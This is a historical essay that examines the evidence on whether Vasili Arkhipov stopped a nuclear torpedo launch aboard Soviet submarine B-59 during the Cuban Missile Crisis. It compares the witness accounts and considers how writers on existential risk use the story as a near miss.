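# Vasili Arkhipov's refusal on submarine B-59 and its use in arguments about catastrophe

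## What happened to submarine B-59 in October 1962

Vasili Arkhipov (1926–1998) was a Soviet naval officer who spent October 1962 aboard the submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships hunted the submarine until it surfaced. Many people now credit Arkhipov with stopping its captain from firing a nuclear torpedo at the ships. Writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) often use the story to show how close a disaster can come, how much can depend on a single part of a system, and how valuable it may be to have someone aboard with the power to refuse. Much of what happened to B-59 can be established without relying on anyone's memory.

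The crisis began in May 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. American spy planes photographed the launch sites in mid-October. On the evening of the 22nd, President John F. Kennedy revealed them on television, demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and announced a naval blockade of the island, which he called a "quarantine." It took effect on the 24th. The most dangerous day was Saturday the 27th, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and Kennedy was stepping up his threats to invade. On the 28th, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

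### Four submarines for Mariel

The missiles were part of a larger deployment, Operation Anadyr, which was also to give the Soviet navy a base in Cuba. According to Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, the plan called for a substantial force that would include seven ballistic-missile submarines. The first wave had only four submarines, B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130, all diesel-electric attack boats of the type NATO called Foxtrot, from the 69th submarine brigade of the Northern Fleet. They left the Kola Bay, near Murmansk, half an hour apart on the night of 1 October, bound for the port of Mariel, west of Havana.

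Each submarine carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear, and a special officer to look after the nuclear one. Few Soviet submarines, if any, had taken such a weapon on an operation before. Drent gives the warhead's yield as 15 kilotons. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) gives the same figure and compares the warhead to the Hiroshima bomb. Other references put the yield at about 10 kilotons. The torpedo had a range of about 19 kilometres. The American officers searching for these submarines did not know that any of them carried a nuclear weapon.

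The orders were hard to carry out because the boats had to travel unseen while averaging ten knots, about twice the speed at which a Foxtrot could stay hidden. Moscow then ordered them to patrol areas of the Sargasso Sea, northeast of Cuba, instead of going on to Mariel. B-4 was less than a day from Mariel when its new orders came. Arkhipov later dated the new orders to 23 October, but Peter Huchthausen, a retired American navy captain who interviewed veterans of both sides for his book *October Fury*, has one of the boats receiving them as early as the 15th. Drent leaves the date open.

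Captain Valentin Savitsky commanded B-59. Ivan Maslennikov was its political officer, the Communist Party's representative on board. Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff, and he was on B-59 because the brigade had spread its staff among the four boats. He held the same rank as Savitsky but was neither the boat's captain nor the brigade's commander, though retellings sometimes say he was. Whether anyone needed his consent to fire is disputed. In July 1961 he had been serving on K-19, the first Soviet nuclear-powered ballistic-missile submarine, when its reactor lost its coolant. Several of the men who improvised a repair died of radiation sickness within weeks.

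### Air, heat and radio

A Foxtrot submarine ran on battery-powered electric motors under water, and the crew had to run its diesel engines to recharge the batteries. The diesels could draw air through a schnorkel, a tube raised just above the waves, but it let in only enough for two of the three engines, and one of those had to drive the boat. On the surface, two or all three engines could charge the batteries, and the crew could much more easily clear the hydrogen that the batteries gave off. Captains therefore preferred to surface at night, although patrol aircraft could find them by radar. The cooling system was adequate in home waters at 6 or 7°C but not in seas at 26 or 27°C, where the crew had to charge more slowly and so stay exposed for longer.

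The American tactic, known as "hunt to exhaustion," was to track a submarine until its battery or air ran out and it had to surface. This required no weapons. Three of the four submarines eventually surfaced within sight of American forces.

The same heat made the boats barely habitable. The only public account Arkhipov is known to have given is *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997), a talk to a Moscow conference. It puts the temperature at 50°C in the compartments and 60 to 65°C by the diesels and in the sonar cabins. Drent gives 40 to 45°C for the coolest spaces. Carbon dioxide was at several times the norm (the English text adds a figure of 1.2 per cent, but doesn't make clear whether this is the limit or the reading). Each man had about 250 grams of fresh water a day, or one cup. Skin rashes spread, and men fainted,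 rested, and went back on watch.

B-59 carried more people than it was designed to support. In addition to its normal crew of seventy, it had Arkhipov and nine radio-intercept operators meant for a shore station in Cuba on board. It also had salt water in the diesel cooling system, leaking seals and broken air compressors, according to veterans' accounts that the Russian journalist Aleksandr Mozgovoi collected and Drent repeats.

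Contact with Moscow was poor in both directions. Headquarters sent its submarine broadcast once a day, at midnight Moscow time, which was late afternoon and still daylight in the Sargasso Sea. A boat had to rise to periscope depth and raise an antenna to hear it. At least one of the captains asked for a later hour and did not get it. The captain of B-36 recalled needing 48 attempts to get one report through to Moscow. The crews relied on bits of American public radio for news of the crisis, and they could not receive it when running deep. Arkhipov said they gathered that things were tense, but learned only on their return how near war had been. A vice admiral then told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

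### The signal to surface

In 1962 navies had no agreed way of telling an unidentified submarine to surface and identify itself, so the Americans devised one. On 23 October, on an admiral's advice, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara chose practice depth charges, explosives about the size of a hand grenade. The next day, in *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962), the State Department sent the instructions to the Soviet government through the American embassy. American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps with a coded sonar signal as well, and a submarine that heard them should surface on an easterly course.

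Kennedy and McNamara discussed the submarine hunt at the White House on 24 October, according to a chronology by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. Kennedy asked what would happen if a submarine refused to surface, because he did not want a Russian submarine to be the first thing his forces attacked. McNamara planned to move it out of the area "by the pressure of potential destruction". So the charges were harmless, but the Americans also meant them to put pressure on the submarine, and a crew that did not know the code would recognise only the pressure.

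Sources disagree on whether B-59 had received the American signaling procedure. Drent writes that Savitsky had received it through Moscow's broadcast. That claim seems to come from Huchthausen's book, in which Moscow relays the notice on 25 October. The National Security Archive's chronology cites the same book for that date, but Drent himself describes the book as novelistic and full of imagined dialogue. The Archive (2012) also reports that the Soviet submarine commanders said in a series of interviews that they never received the message.

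Their denial is better supported than the claim that the notice arrived, because it comes first-hand from several men, while the claim goes back to a single popular book. It isn't proof, though, because Savitsky had died by 1997, and the captains who gave those later interviews were speaking for other boats and recalling decades later whether they had heard a radio message. B-59 was heading east when it surfaced, as the procedure specified, which could suggest that it had received the notice. But east was also the way out of the search area, and the other boats that surfaced went east too. Moscow may well have sent the notice and B-59 missed it, which could easily happen with only one daylight broadcast a day.

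### 27 October, under water

An American patrol plane sighted B-59 on the surface southwest of Bermuda at dusk on October 25, and the Navy listed it as contact C-19. The aircraft carrier *Randolph* and its destroyers closed in. Before dawn on the 27th, one of the carrier's Tracker aircraft, launched in heavy rain, detected the submarine with sonobuoys (floating microphones). Relays of aircraft followed and began dropping signal charges. In the afternoon a crew spotted the submarine's snorkel, which vanished at once. Three helicopters joined the search and lowered sonar into the water. After one set of charges, a helicopter's sonar operators heard what they took for hatches slamming shut, according to the air group's report, as cited by the National Security Archive (2022).

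Drent says these forces held B-59 under for eighteen hours, but his own notes don't quite support that. According to the notes, the boat was on the surface in rain squalls, apparently unaware of the aircraft, until another Tracker sighted it at around 09:00 and it dived. The whole pursuit lasted about eighteen hours, but B-59's last long stretch underwater lasted twelve at most. Conditions aboard were still bad, as the boat had dived with a low battery charge, only the emergency ventilation was running, and carbon dioxide was nearing the danger level.

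Records made at the time cover the last part of the hunt. The U.S. Navy's *Deck Log Book of the U.S.S. Beale* (1962) shows that the destroyer left the carrier group at 15:50 with two others, the *Cony* and the *Murray*, heading at 25 knots to investigate an unidentified contact. By 16:40 all three held it on sonar and were circling. At 16:59 the *Beale* dropped five hand grenades "as a challenge to submarine for identification". There was no response, either then or when the crew tried sonar at 17:10. The *Cony*, according to the Archive's summary of its log, dropped five grenades at 17:29, and by 17:33 all three ships had finished their challenges. The *Beale* then circled more tightly.

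B-59 stayed submerged for another three hours and seventeen minutes. An officer of the *Cony* recalled in Task & Purpose that the destroyers pounded the hull with sonar for about four hours after finding the submarine, which fits the log. The Russians aboard counted fourteen surface ships. Three were overhead, but the carrier *Randolph* was only thirteen miles away, and Drent suggests the crew was hearing the whole group, the carrier and eight destroyers.

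The destroyers' grenades and the aircraft's practice charges held roughly the same amount of explosive, and American crews routinely used both in exercises with their own submarines. But the destroyers were directly above B-59 and may have dropped their grenades closer to it. John Peterson, an officer on one of the destroyers, conceded at a conference in Havana in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the men in the submarine.

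### On the surface

B-59 surfaced at 20:50. The *Beale*'s officers identified it as a Foxtrot, moving slowly east, and logged its position as 27°36′ north, 66° west. That is roughly 300 nautical miles south of Bermuda and about twice as far from the nearest Cuban coast, so accounts that place the submarine "off Cuba" somewhat exaggerate how close it was. On the Soviet navy's map of the deployment, B-59's position falls in the margin above the frame.

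The witnesses disagree about whether the danger came before or after B-59 surfaced at 20:50. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team aboard, places the captain's alleged order to ready the nuclear torpedo under water, while grenades were exploding nearby. The Archive's 2022 account, which draws on Arkhipov's talk and an interview with Ryurik Ketov, the captain of B-4, places it in the first moments on the surface, when Savitsky and Arkhipov had climbed to the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers keep watch.

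The main events after B-59 surfaced are well documented. At 20:52, two minutes after the boat broke surface, aircraft began lighting it up and photographing it. At 22:00 the *Beale* approached from astern for close photographs, passing at 500 yards while its 24-inch searchlight and the aircraft searchlights lit the submarine. It finished at 22:29. Arkhipov also remembered twelve passes by aircraft, some of them 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, and over 300 rounds of cannon fire alongside the boat. The flight reports record no firing, and Drent points out that Trackers carried no guns.

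The *Cony*'s crew asked by flashing lamp what ship this was, and at 21:20 logged the answer "Korabl X" ("Ship X"). B-59's crew declined help. Huchthausen's and Mozgovoi's books both say a jazz band was playing on one of the destroyers, though the *Cony*'s log doesn't mention one. According to the Archive's chronology, Savitsky concluded from signs like the music that there was no war.

For the next two days B-59 sailed east with American destroyers around it, charging its batteries. The carrier left with boiler trouble, and the number of escorts fell. Savitsky's crew built a dummy radar target out of packing cases and flooded the boat down until it was ready to dive. On the morning of the 29th the destroyer *Barry* took over the watch alone, staying 2,000 yards away. According to the U.S. Navy's *Deck Log Book of the U.S.S. Barry* (1962), the submarine "submerged without warning" at 18:14,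 and the ship lost contact within five minutes. The Archive's chronology gives the time as 18:40, and its 2022 account puts the escape a day earlier, but the log is the more reliable source. Aircraft picked up traces of B-59 until 6 November, but no American ship forced it to surface again.

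## Whether Arkhipov stopped a launch: the witnesses and the doubts

The Americans who kept the logs could not know what Savitsky said inside his boat. The only evidence is what participants recalled later. The first such account appeared in mid-1995, 33 years after the event, in an article by Aleksandr Mozgovoi in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, headlined "In Case of Ambush—Use Nuclear Weapons". His source was Vadim Orlov. Until then the veterans had kept the incident to themselves, though a doubter would say it never happened.

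### Orlov: an order under water

Orlov was a 25-year-old senior lieutenant on his first long submarine voyage. He had lived in the United States as a boy, and he thought the navy picked him to lead B-59's radio-intercept team for his good English. He says he helped the navigator plot the American ships' movements during the chase. That job would probably have kept him in or near the control room, so he could have heard what he reports.

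Orlov's fullest account in English, *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, comes from Mozgovoi's 2002 book. It describes about four hours of explosions that felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone beat it with a sledgehammer. After a blast stronger than the grenades, Savitsky, who was exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, lost his temper. He summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready for battle. Orlov recalls him shouting that the war might already have started, and "We will die, but we will sink them all". But Savitsky did not fire. He "was able to rein in his wrath", consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

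Arkhipov plays a surprisingly small part in this account. Savitsky controls his own temper, and Arkhipov is one of two men he consults. Orlov does not report what either man said. Later retellings gave Arkhipov a larger part. Burr and Blanton, summarising the passage in October 2002, wrote that he calmed the captain down. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, later reported that he refused to allow the torpedo to be fired. Orlov may have said more in person at a conference in Havana in October 2002, where he gave what the National Security Archive calls an "updated account". The story first drew wide attention outside Russia at that conference.

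The timing also weakens his account. The three destroyers had finished dropping grenades by 17:33, and B-59 surfaced at 20:50. If the outburst followed the last big explosion, the decision to surface came hours later, and the two may have been largely unrelated. Komarov (2022), in *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"), argues that Savitsky surfaced because his battery had run down, not in response to American signals.

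Burr and Blanton report that by the time of the Havana conference, Orlov thought the main danger had been an accident, caused by men and machines working under terrible strain, rather than an unauthorised launch. He wasn't retracting his earlier account, and the two views are compatible, but his emphasis was now very different from that of the 1995 headline.

As of 2003, the Russian account of the order still came from this one man. Drent noticed that neither Mozgovoi nor Huchthausen had used Arkhipov as a source, though between them they had interviewed some 25 Russian officers. He also warned that both books contained *vranyo*, a Russian kind of good-natured tall story.

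### Arkhipov: a captain who could give no orders

Arkhipov had answered Mozgovoi at the Moscow conference of October 1997, the year before he died. He called the article's title "odious" and its purpose "vile", and said the article was part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He then raised the question of why the submarine had not used its weapons.

Arkhipov's answer concerned the first moments on the surface. Savitsky's written instructions allowed him to use conventional weapons if someone attacked the boat. Arkhipov said that when an aircraft opened fire, Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive by instinct, and once they were under water nobody would have stopped to ask whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. But one to three seconds before it fired, the aircraft switched on searchlights that blinded everyone on the conning tower, and Savitsky "physically could not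 give any orders". When he could see again, the shots were plainly going past the boat, and the later passes worried him less.

Arkhipov used the word "nuclear" only when he quoted Mozgovoi's headline, and he didn't describe anyone restraining anyone else. The National Security Archive nevertheless reads the talk as implicit confirmation of the nuclear story, which seems too generous. Arkhipov confirmed that there was a shock on the surface and that a captain who misread it might have started shooting. But he contradicted the story about the order, since in his account the captain was in no state to give one. The best argument for the Archive's reading is that Arkhipov attacked the newspaper's motives but didn't call Orlov a liar, although he had a perfect opportunity to do so with the captains of the other three boats present.

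He was also the only surviving eyewitness to the exchange on the conning tower, according to the Archive, so his silence is some evidence, however it is interpreted. His memory was not perfect. Komarov points out that his account has B-59 surfacing in the morning twilight of the 28th, while the American ships' logs record it surfacing in full darkness on the evening of the 27th. It was then about four in the morning in Moscow, which may explain the mistake.

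### The accounts of 2012

Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive, took the subject from journalism into an academic journal. Savranskaya (2005), in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, combined eyewitness interviews with Russian publications and declassified documents from both sides. She concluded that bad communications, failing equipment and the tactical situation might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear torpedoes on more than one occasion. Her claim was broader than Orlov's because it attributed the danger to the conditions in which several crews were working, whereas Mozgovoi's story had depended on one captain's temper. It was also more careful, because she wrote only that commanders might have contemplated using the torpedoes, not that any had ordered their use.

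Seven years later she interviewed Ryurik Ketov, whose account is second-hand because he was commanding another submarine, B-4, that night. In Ketov's version, Savitsky believed on surfacing that the war had begun. He panicked and called for an urgent dive and for torpedo number one, which had the nuclear warhead, to be prepared. He tried to go below, but the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

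Two of B-59's officers also published memoirs in 2012, in a collection edited by Admiral V. V. Naumov. One of them, Anatoly Leonenko, commanded the boat's torpedo department, which makes him the most useful witness after Arkhipov. Leonenko, whom Komarov quotes at length, describes two orders.

The first came under water, when the battery was empty and Savitsky had decided to surface. He called Leonenko to the control room and told him to go aft to the seventh compartment and ready the torpedo tubes there before they surfaced. The stern tubes held conventional homing torpedoes for self-defence. When Leonenko passed on the order, the lieutenant in charge of the torpedo group froze. Petty officer Kalita objected that this meant war, and that they were supposed to be at home with their waiting fiancées. Leonenko swore at them and they carried out the order. He then went back to the control room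 to report.

Savitsky gave the second order on the surface. He, Arkhipov and a signalman had climbed to the conning tower when aircraft came in low with searchlights on and, Leonenko believed, guns firing. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to ready bow tubes 1 and 2. Tube 1 held the nuclear torpedo. On his way down, the signalman got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight and held up Savitsky, since by custom the captain leaves the conning tower last. Arkhipov noticed that an American ship was signalling them by lamp and cancelled the dive. The Americans asked whose ship it was. The Soviet crew answered that it belonged to the USSR and told them to stop the provocation.

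The Archive lists Viktor Mikhailov, who led the helmsmen in the navigation department, among those who confirm that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo. But the passages Komarov quotes from Mikhailov's memoir describe the chase, the heat and the searchlights that made the conning tower as bright as day, and don't mention a torpedo order.

The historian Serhii Plokhy used both memoirs in his book *Nuclear Folly* (2021), which brought the surface version to many English readers. His short account in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think* changes some important details. He describes the signalman as stuck behind Savitsky, who is already on his way down into the boat shouting orders, whereas Leonenko and Ketov place the signalman in front, blocking the captain's way. Plokhy also has Arkhipov respond to an American apology, but in Leonenko's account the Americans only ask the submarine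 to identify itself.

The account of the apology comes from an American witness, Gary Slaughter, then a 23-year-old ensign who handled signals on the destroyer *Cony*. In Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis*, he recalls about an hour of uneasy calm after B-59 surfaced and declined help. Then a Neptune patrol plane flew over, dropping incendiary devices that flashed to trigger its cameras. Savitsky turned the submarine until its bow tubes pointed at the *Cony*. Slaughter's captain told him to apologise by signal lamp, and B-59 shut its tube doors and turned back east.

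Parts of Slaughter's account are doubtful. He had read *October Fury* before giving it and repeats Savitsky's outburst as fact, and he doesn't explain how anyone on a destroyer at night could tell whether a submarine's torpedo doors were open. He also remembers passing bread and cigarettes across to the Russians, a story that Drent considers almost certainly apocryphal. But the flashes he describes could explain why Arkhipov and Leonenko both remembered heavy gunfire, which the American flight reports don't mention. Incendiaries bursting overhead could easily have been mistaken for gunfire.

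### Whether the versions fit together

| Witness | Where he was | When the danger came | What Savitsky ordered | What Arkhipov did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard, probably near the control room | Under water | The nuclear torpedo made ready | Savitsky consulted him before surfacing |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | On the surface | Nothing, because he was blinded | Not mentioned |
| Ketov, interviewed by Savranskaya | On another submarine | On the surface | A dive, and the nuclear torpedo prepared; the order went no further | Called the captain back and calmed him |
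| Leonenko, quoted by Komarov | Aboard, in the stern and then the control room | On the surface, after an earlier order under water | Stern tubes first; later a dive and tubes 1 and 2 | Saw the lamp and cancelled the dive |

Peace News tried to combine these accounts by saying that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo twice, once under water and once on the surface, and wrote that Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov all agree on the first occasion. But in the text that Komarov quotes, Leonenko says the underwater order concerned conventional torpedoes, which were at the other end of the boat from the nuclear one.

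The accounts fit together better if Leonenko is right about both orders. Orlov, somewhere near the control room, would have seen an exhausted captain summon a torpedo officer and tell him to get weapons ready shortly before the boat surfaced. If Orlov mistook Leonenko for the special officer who looked after the nuclear torpedo, or merged the two orders in his memory over 33 years, he could have arrived at something close to the story he told Mozgovoi. This is a guess, but it would explain why Leonenko doesn't remember the most alarming torpedo order of the voyage. The timing also fits better, since Leonenko places the first order just before the boat surfaced, well after the last of the destroyers' grenades.

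Ketov's and Leonenko's accounts are easy to reconcile, because men in the control room could have heard an order shouted from above without passing it forward to the bow. But Leonenko reports Savitsky's command word for word, even though he says the noise drowned out speech in the control room. He may have heard the command during a lull, or learned of it later from someone else.

Leonenko places the fright before the submarine identified itself, whereas Slaughter places it afterwards. The destroyers' logs match Leonenko's order, with the first aircraft lights at 20:52 and the submarine's reply about its identity at 21:20. Perhaps there were two frights, the later one during the close photography, which began about an hour after the boat surfaced.

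In Arkhipov's account, the captain gives no order at all, which cannot be reconciled with the other accounts. Either Arkhipov was protecting a dead colleague or the other witnesses described an order that was never given.

### The case for doubt, and the replies

When the story spread in 2002, the other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order. The most forceful was Nikolai Shumkov of B-130, who had fired live nuclear torpedoes in tests near Novaya Zemlya. Komarov quotes him telling the newspaper *Trud* that October that only the navy's commander-in-chief could authorise even an ordinary torpedo, and only the defence minister a nuclear one. Shumkov also said that nothing of the kind had happened on any of the boats, and that if Savitsky and Arkhipov had discussed it, Orlov could not have been near enough to hear.

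Shumkov knew the weapon, but he wasn't on B-59. The rule he gave for ordinary torpedoes is stricter than the written instruction Arkhipov quoted, which allowed their use against an armed attack. A rule against firing is also poor evidence that a half-suffocated man didn't call for it. Shumkov's blanket denial conflicts with a story about him in Huchthausen's book. As Burr and Blanton relate it, he ordered B-130's torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress his political officer, then told his subordinates he didn't intend to use it. Either Huchthausen's story is wrong or Shumkov's recollection in *Trud* was selective.

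Ketov may have been one of the commanders who disbelieved Orlov in 2002. Burr and Blanton do not name them, but there were only three commanders besides the late Savitsky, and Ketov was one. If he did disbelieve Orlov, he had changed his mind by 2012. His version and Leonenko's memoir, published the same year, both include the blocked stairway and the American lamp, so the two may not be independent.

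The closest thing to a contemporary Soviet record is a draft report that the commanders prepared in December 1962 for a briefing in Moscow the next month. Ketov gave it to Savranskaya in 2012, and the National Security Archive thinks Arkhipov probably wrote it. The drafters complained that the American forces were "a hundred times stronger" and even claimed that someone had fired a torpedo at B-36 and missed, but they reported no incident on B-59.

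The Archive takes this silence as a sign that the commanders meant to keep the matter secret. That is believable, because nobody would volunteer to a room of marshals that a captain had called for a nuclear torpedo without permission. But the argument assumes that the incident happened, and the report would look the same if it had not.

The historian Sergey Radchenko, who has written on Soviet decision-making in the crisis, is the best-known recent sceptic. In *'Closer now than ever'*, an interview Meduza published in December 2024, he says the Arkhipov story is "all oral history" and not particularly convincing. He had hoped that the files the Russian Defence Ministry declassified in May 2022 would help clarify what happened, but he found nothing. He adds that this proves nothing, since a report from the submarine may still exist.

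His caution is fair, but he makes the evidence sound thinner than it is. He calls it "a piece of oral history" that Savranskaya unearthed, but Mozgovoi had published Orlov's story long before her article, and Leonenko had written his own memoir. The files were also a limited test. Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes over 30 documents now available in English. They include reports of close calls between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, but much of the collection concerns the troops in Cuba. The records of Operation Kama, the submarines' part of the deployment, remain closed.

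Even those may not settle the question. Komarov doubts that anyone will ever see written proof of the order. Nobody made sound recordings. The watch officers kept a rough log in pencil, which the crew later had to destroy. Savitsky would hardly have let them copy an entry into the clean log if it showed that he had broken the rules on nuclear weapons. The lack of a document is therefore weak evidence that he never gave the order, but people who believe he did are unlikely ever to produce one.

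Komarov's verdict carries some weight because he writes to defend the Soviet navy and complains of American authors who portray its captains as half mad. Yet after quoting Leonenko, he allows that Savitsky may have given the order for tubes 1 and 2 in the heat of the moment, and he credits Arkhipov with staying calm and defusing the situation.

### How good the evidence is for each claim

Good evidence shows that American aircraft dazzled and alarmed the officers on the conning tower soon after B-59 surfaced, and that the officers thought an attack was possible. Arkhipov and Leonenko both remember this, and Slaughter describes a similar scene from the American side. The aircraft were overhead within two minutes, according to the *Beale*'s log.

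It is plausible that Savitsky then ordered the crew to dive and ready tubes 1 and 2, one of which held a nuclear torpedo. Leonenko is a good witness and had no obvious reason to embarrass his captain, but Ketov's support is second-hand and Arkhipov contradicts them both. The same testimony makes it plausible that Arkhipov recognised the American signals and stopped the dive. He did not mention this himself, perhaps out of modesty or loyalty, or perhaps because it did not happen.

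The evidence that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo earlier, while the submarine was still under water, is weaker, though the claim is barely plausible. It rests on Orlov's account, and the officer who ran the torpedo department remembers a different order. It is much easier to believe that Savitsky lost his temper during the chase than that he called for the nuclear torpedo.

The claim that the crew began arming the nuclear torpedo is unsupported. Ketov denies that the order got that far, and Orlov does not say that anyone carried it out. The claim that Savitsky gave a command to fire is also unsupported, since even in the most dramatic testimony he asks only for the torpedo to be made ready. Arkhipov's famous refusal is unsupported too. In Orlov's printed account Arkhipov is consulted, and in Ketov's and Leonenko's he points out a signal lamp or cancels a dive, but none of these accounts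 describes Savitsky asking for his consent to fire and Arkhipov refusing.

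## How near a miss it was: from one torpedo to nuclear war

A near miss is an event in which a disaster did not happen but would have if a few things had gone differently. Calling something a near miss is therefore a claim about what would have happened, and a frightening description of the event isn't enough to establish it. Whether B-59 was a near miss also depends on which disaster one means, because the submarine may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo without bringing the world close to nuclear war.

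In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the report to his superiors. The report was a false alarm, but it was a near miss only if his superiors would probably have fired back. A situation can also be dangerous because disaster is unusually likely, even if no single event has come close to causing it. The hunt for the four Soviet submarines would have been dangerous in this sense even if every captain had stayed calm. During that dangerous week, the officers on B-59 seem to have mistaken searchlights and flares for an attack. Whether this false alarm was also a near miss depends on what Savitsky, his crew and two governments would have done next.

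### What people have inferred from the story

The best-known verdict came from Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, who said at the Havana conference in October 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world". Lloyd's Boston Globe report from the conference, *Soviets Close to Using A-Bomb in 1962 Crisis, Forum Is Told*, gives Blanton's reasons, which were that he had checked Orlov's version against the American deck logs and that Arkhipov had not denied it. But the logs can confirm only the chase and the grenades, and Arkhipov's failure to deny the story is weak evidence for so large a claim. Blanton was more careful in print later that month, when he and Burr called Orlov's description of the order controversial and credited the peaceful outcome to "cool heads, professionalism, and some amount of luck".

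Max Tegmark is a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), he compares the world's nuclear arsenals to a machine with two knobs, one for its explosive power and one for P, the probability that it goes off in any given year. He draws a limited conclusion from the many close calls, arguing that they show P is not zero and that without people like Arkhipov and Petrov "we might already have had a global nuclear war". Tegmark also worries about handing military decisions to computers, but his example there is Petrov, who ignored a protocol that a computer would have followed.

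Two years later, the Future of Life Institute dropped the "might" when it gave Arkhipov's family the first Future of Life Award, with $50,000. Its *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017) states that he "single-handedly prevented nuclear war" by using a power of veto. The same sentence appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Arkhipov Family awarded Future of Life Award*. Tegmark called Arkhipov "arguably the most important person in modern history". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, argued that the world will badly need more people like Arkhipov, because this century's technologies may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

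*The Precipice* (Ord 2020), an Oxford philosopher's book on existential risk, tells the story in its first few pages. In Ord's version, the political officer consents to the launch, which would have been enough on any of the other three boats, but "by the purest luck" B-59 is carrying the commander of the whole flotilla, who refuses. This gets Arkhipov's post wrong, and Orlov never says that the political officer agreed. Ord also has the submarine hiding deep underwater for days, though it had been on the surface that morning. He is more careful in his inference, allowing that Savitsky might not have followed through and concluding that the world came "precariously close" to a nuclear strike on the American ships, which would most likely have led to full-scale war.

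The story also circulates in effective altruism, a movement Ord helped start, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. A post on the EA Forum, *Arkhipov & the submarine B-59's missile*, recounts the refusal but notes that accounts conflict and that the orders about the torpedo seem to have been unclear and too permissive. An editor of the forum's reference entry on Arkhipov changed "thus averting" a large-scale nuclear war to "likely averting" one. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors have since applied the story to AI.

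### Five steps from the conning tower to catastrophe

The full argument, which few of these writers set out, has five steps:

1. Without Arkhipov, Savitsky's order would have stood.
2. The crew would have armed and fired the torpedo, and it would have worked.
3. The United States would have answered with nuclear weapons.
4. The exchange would have grown into a general nuclear war.
5. That war would have been an existential catastrophe.

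Most of the evidence that the order would have stood without Arkhipov comes from Ketov and Leonenko, who both describe him noticing the American signal lamp and stopping the dive. But there were other obstacles to a launch. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, quotes Ketov as crediting "a delay in diving time" as well as Arkhipov's prudence. The blocked hatch might have given Savitsky time to see the lamp himself. Orlov says Savitsky controlled his own temper, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *To the Brink of Armageddon* describes him calming down without mentioning Arkhipov at that point. The order was also only to ready the torpedo, so Savitsky would still have had to decide to fire it.

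If Savitsky had decided to fire, the destroyers were well within the torpedo's range of 19 kilometres, and its nuclear warhead could have sunk several of them. The carrier *Randolph*, thirteen miles away during the chase, was probably just out of reach. It is less clear that the crew could or would have armed the weapon. In Huchthausen's story about B-130, as Burr and Blanton relate it, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo warned Shumkov that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. If that is true, and the same restriction applied on B-59, Savitsky's order might have failed even without Arkhipov's refusal. It isn't clear whether the restriction was a physical lock or only a rule, which a desperate captain might have overridden. Shumkov reportedly had another reason not to fire: "we would go up with it if we did". Savitsky's outburst, if Orlov remembered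 it correctly, suggests that he had already accepted that.

The American forces could have replied with nuclear weapons without waiting for bombers or missiles. Their aircraft carriers carried nuclear depth charges, and the navy kept more at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba, complete except for the fissile material. Carl Seiberlich, a retired rear admiral, told Burr in 2002 that the United States would have made a "nuclear counter-response". Ord cites McNamara as saying much the same, but McNamara was talking about a nuclear attack on American troops, which fits an invasion of Cuba better than an explosion at sea.

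Kennedy's behaviour is the best reason for doubting that the United States would have retaliated automatically. He had agreed to strike Cuba at once if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but when they did so that same Saturday, he called off the strike. The historian Sheldon Stern, who listened to hundreds of hours of White House recordings, writes in History News Network's *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020) that Kennedy would never have chosen the nuclear option. But the U-2 had only one pilot, and the loss of several destroyers to a nuclear weapon would have put Kennedy under far greater pressure. He might have seen dropping a nuclear depth charge on a submarine as a restrained response.

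Whether such an exchange would have grown depends partly on Khrushchev, who was at least as frightened as Kennedy. On 22 October he had ordered his commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons, and he was horrified when Castro urged him to strike first if the Americans invaded. The United States also had about twenty times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. On 28 October, the morning after the B-59 incident, he accepted a settlement. He seems unlikely to have answered the loss of one submarine by starting a war he expected to be suicidal.

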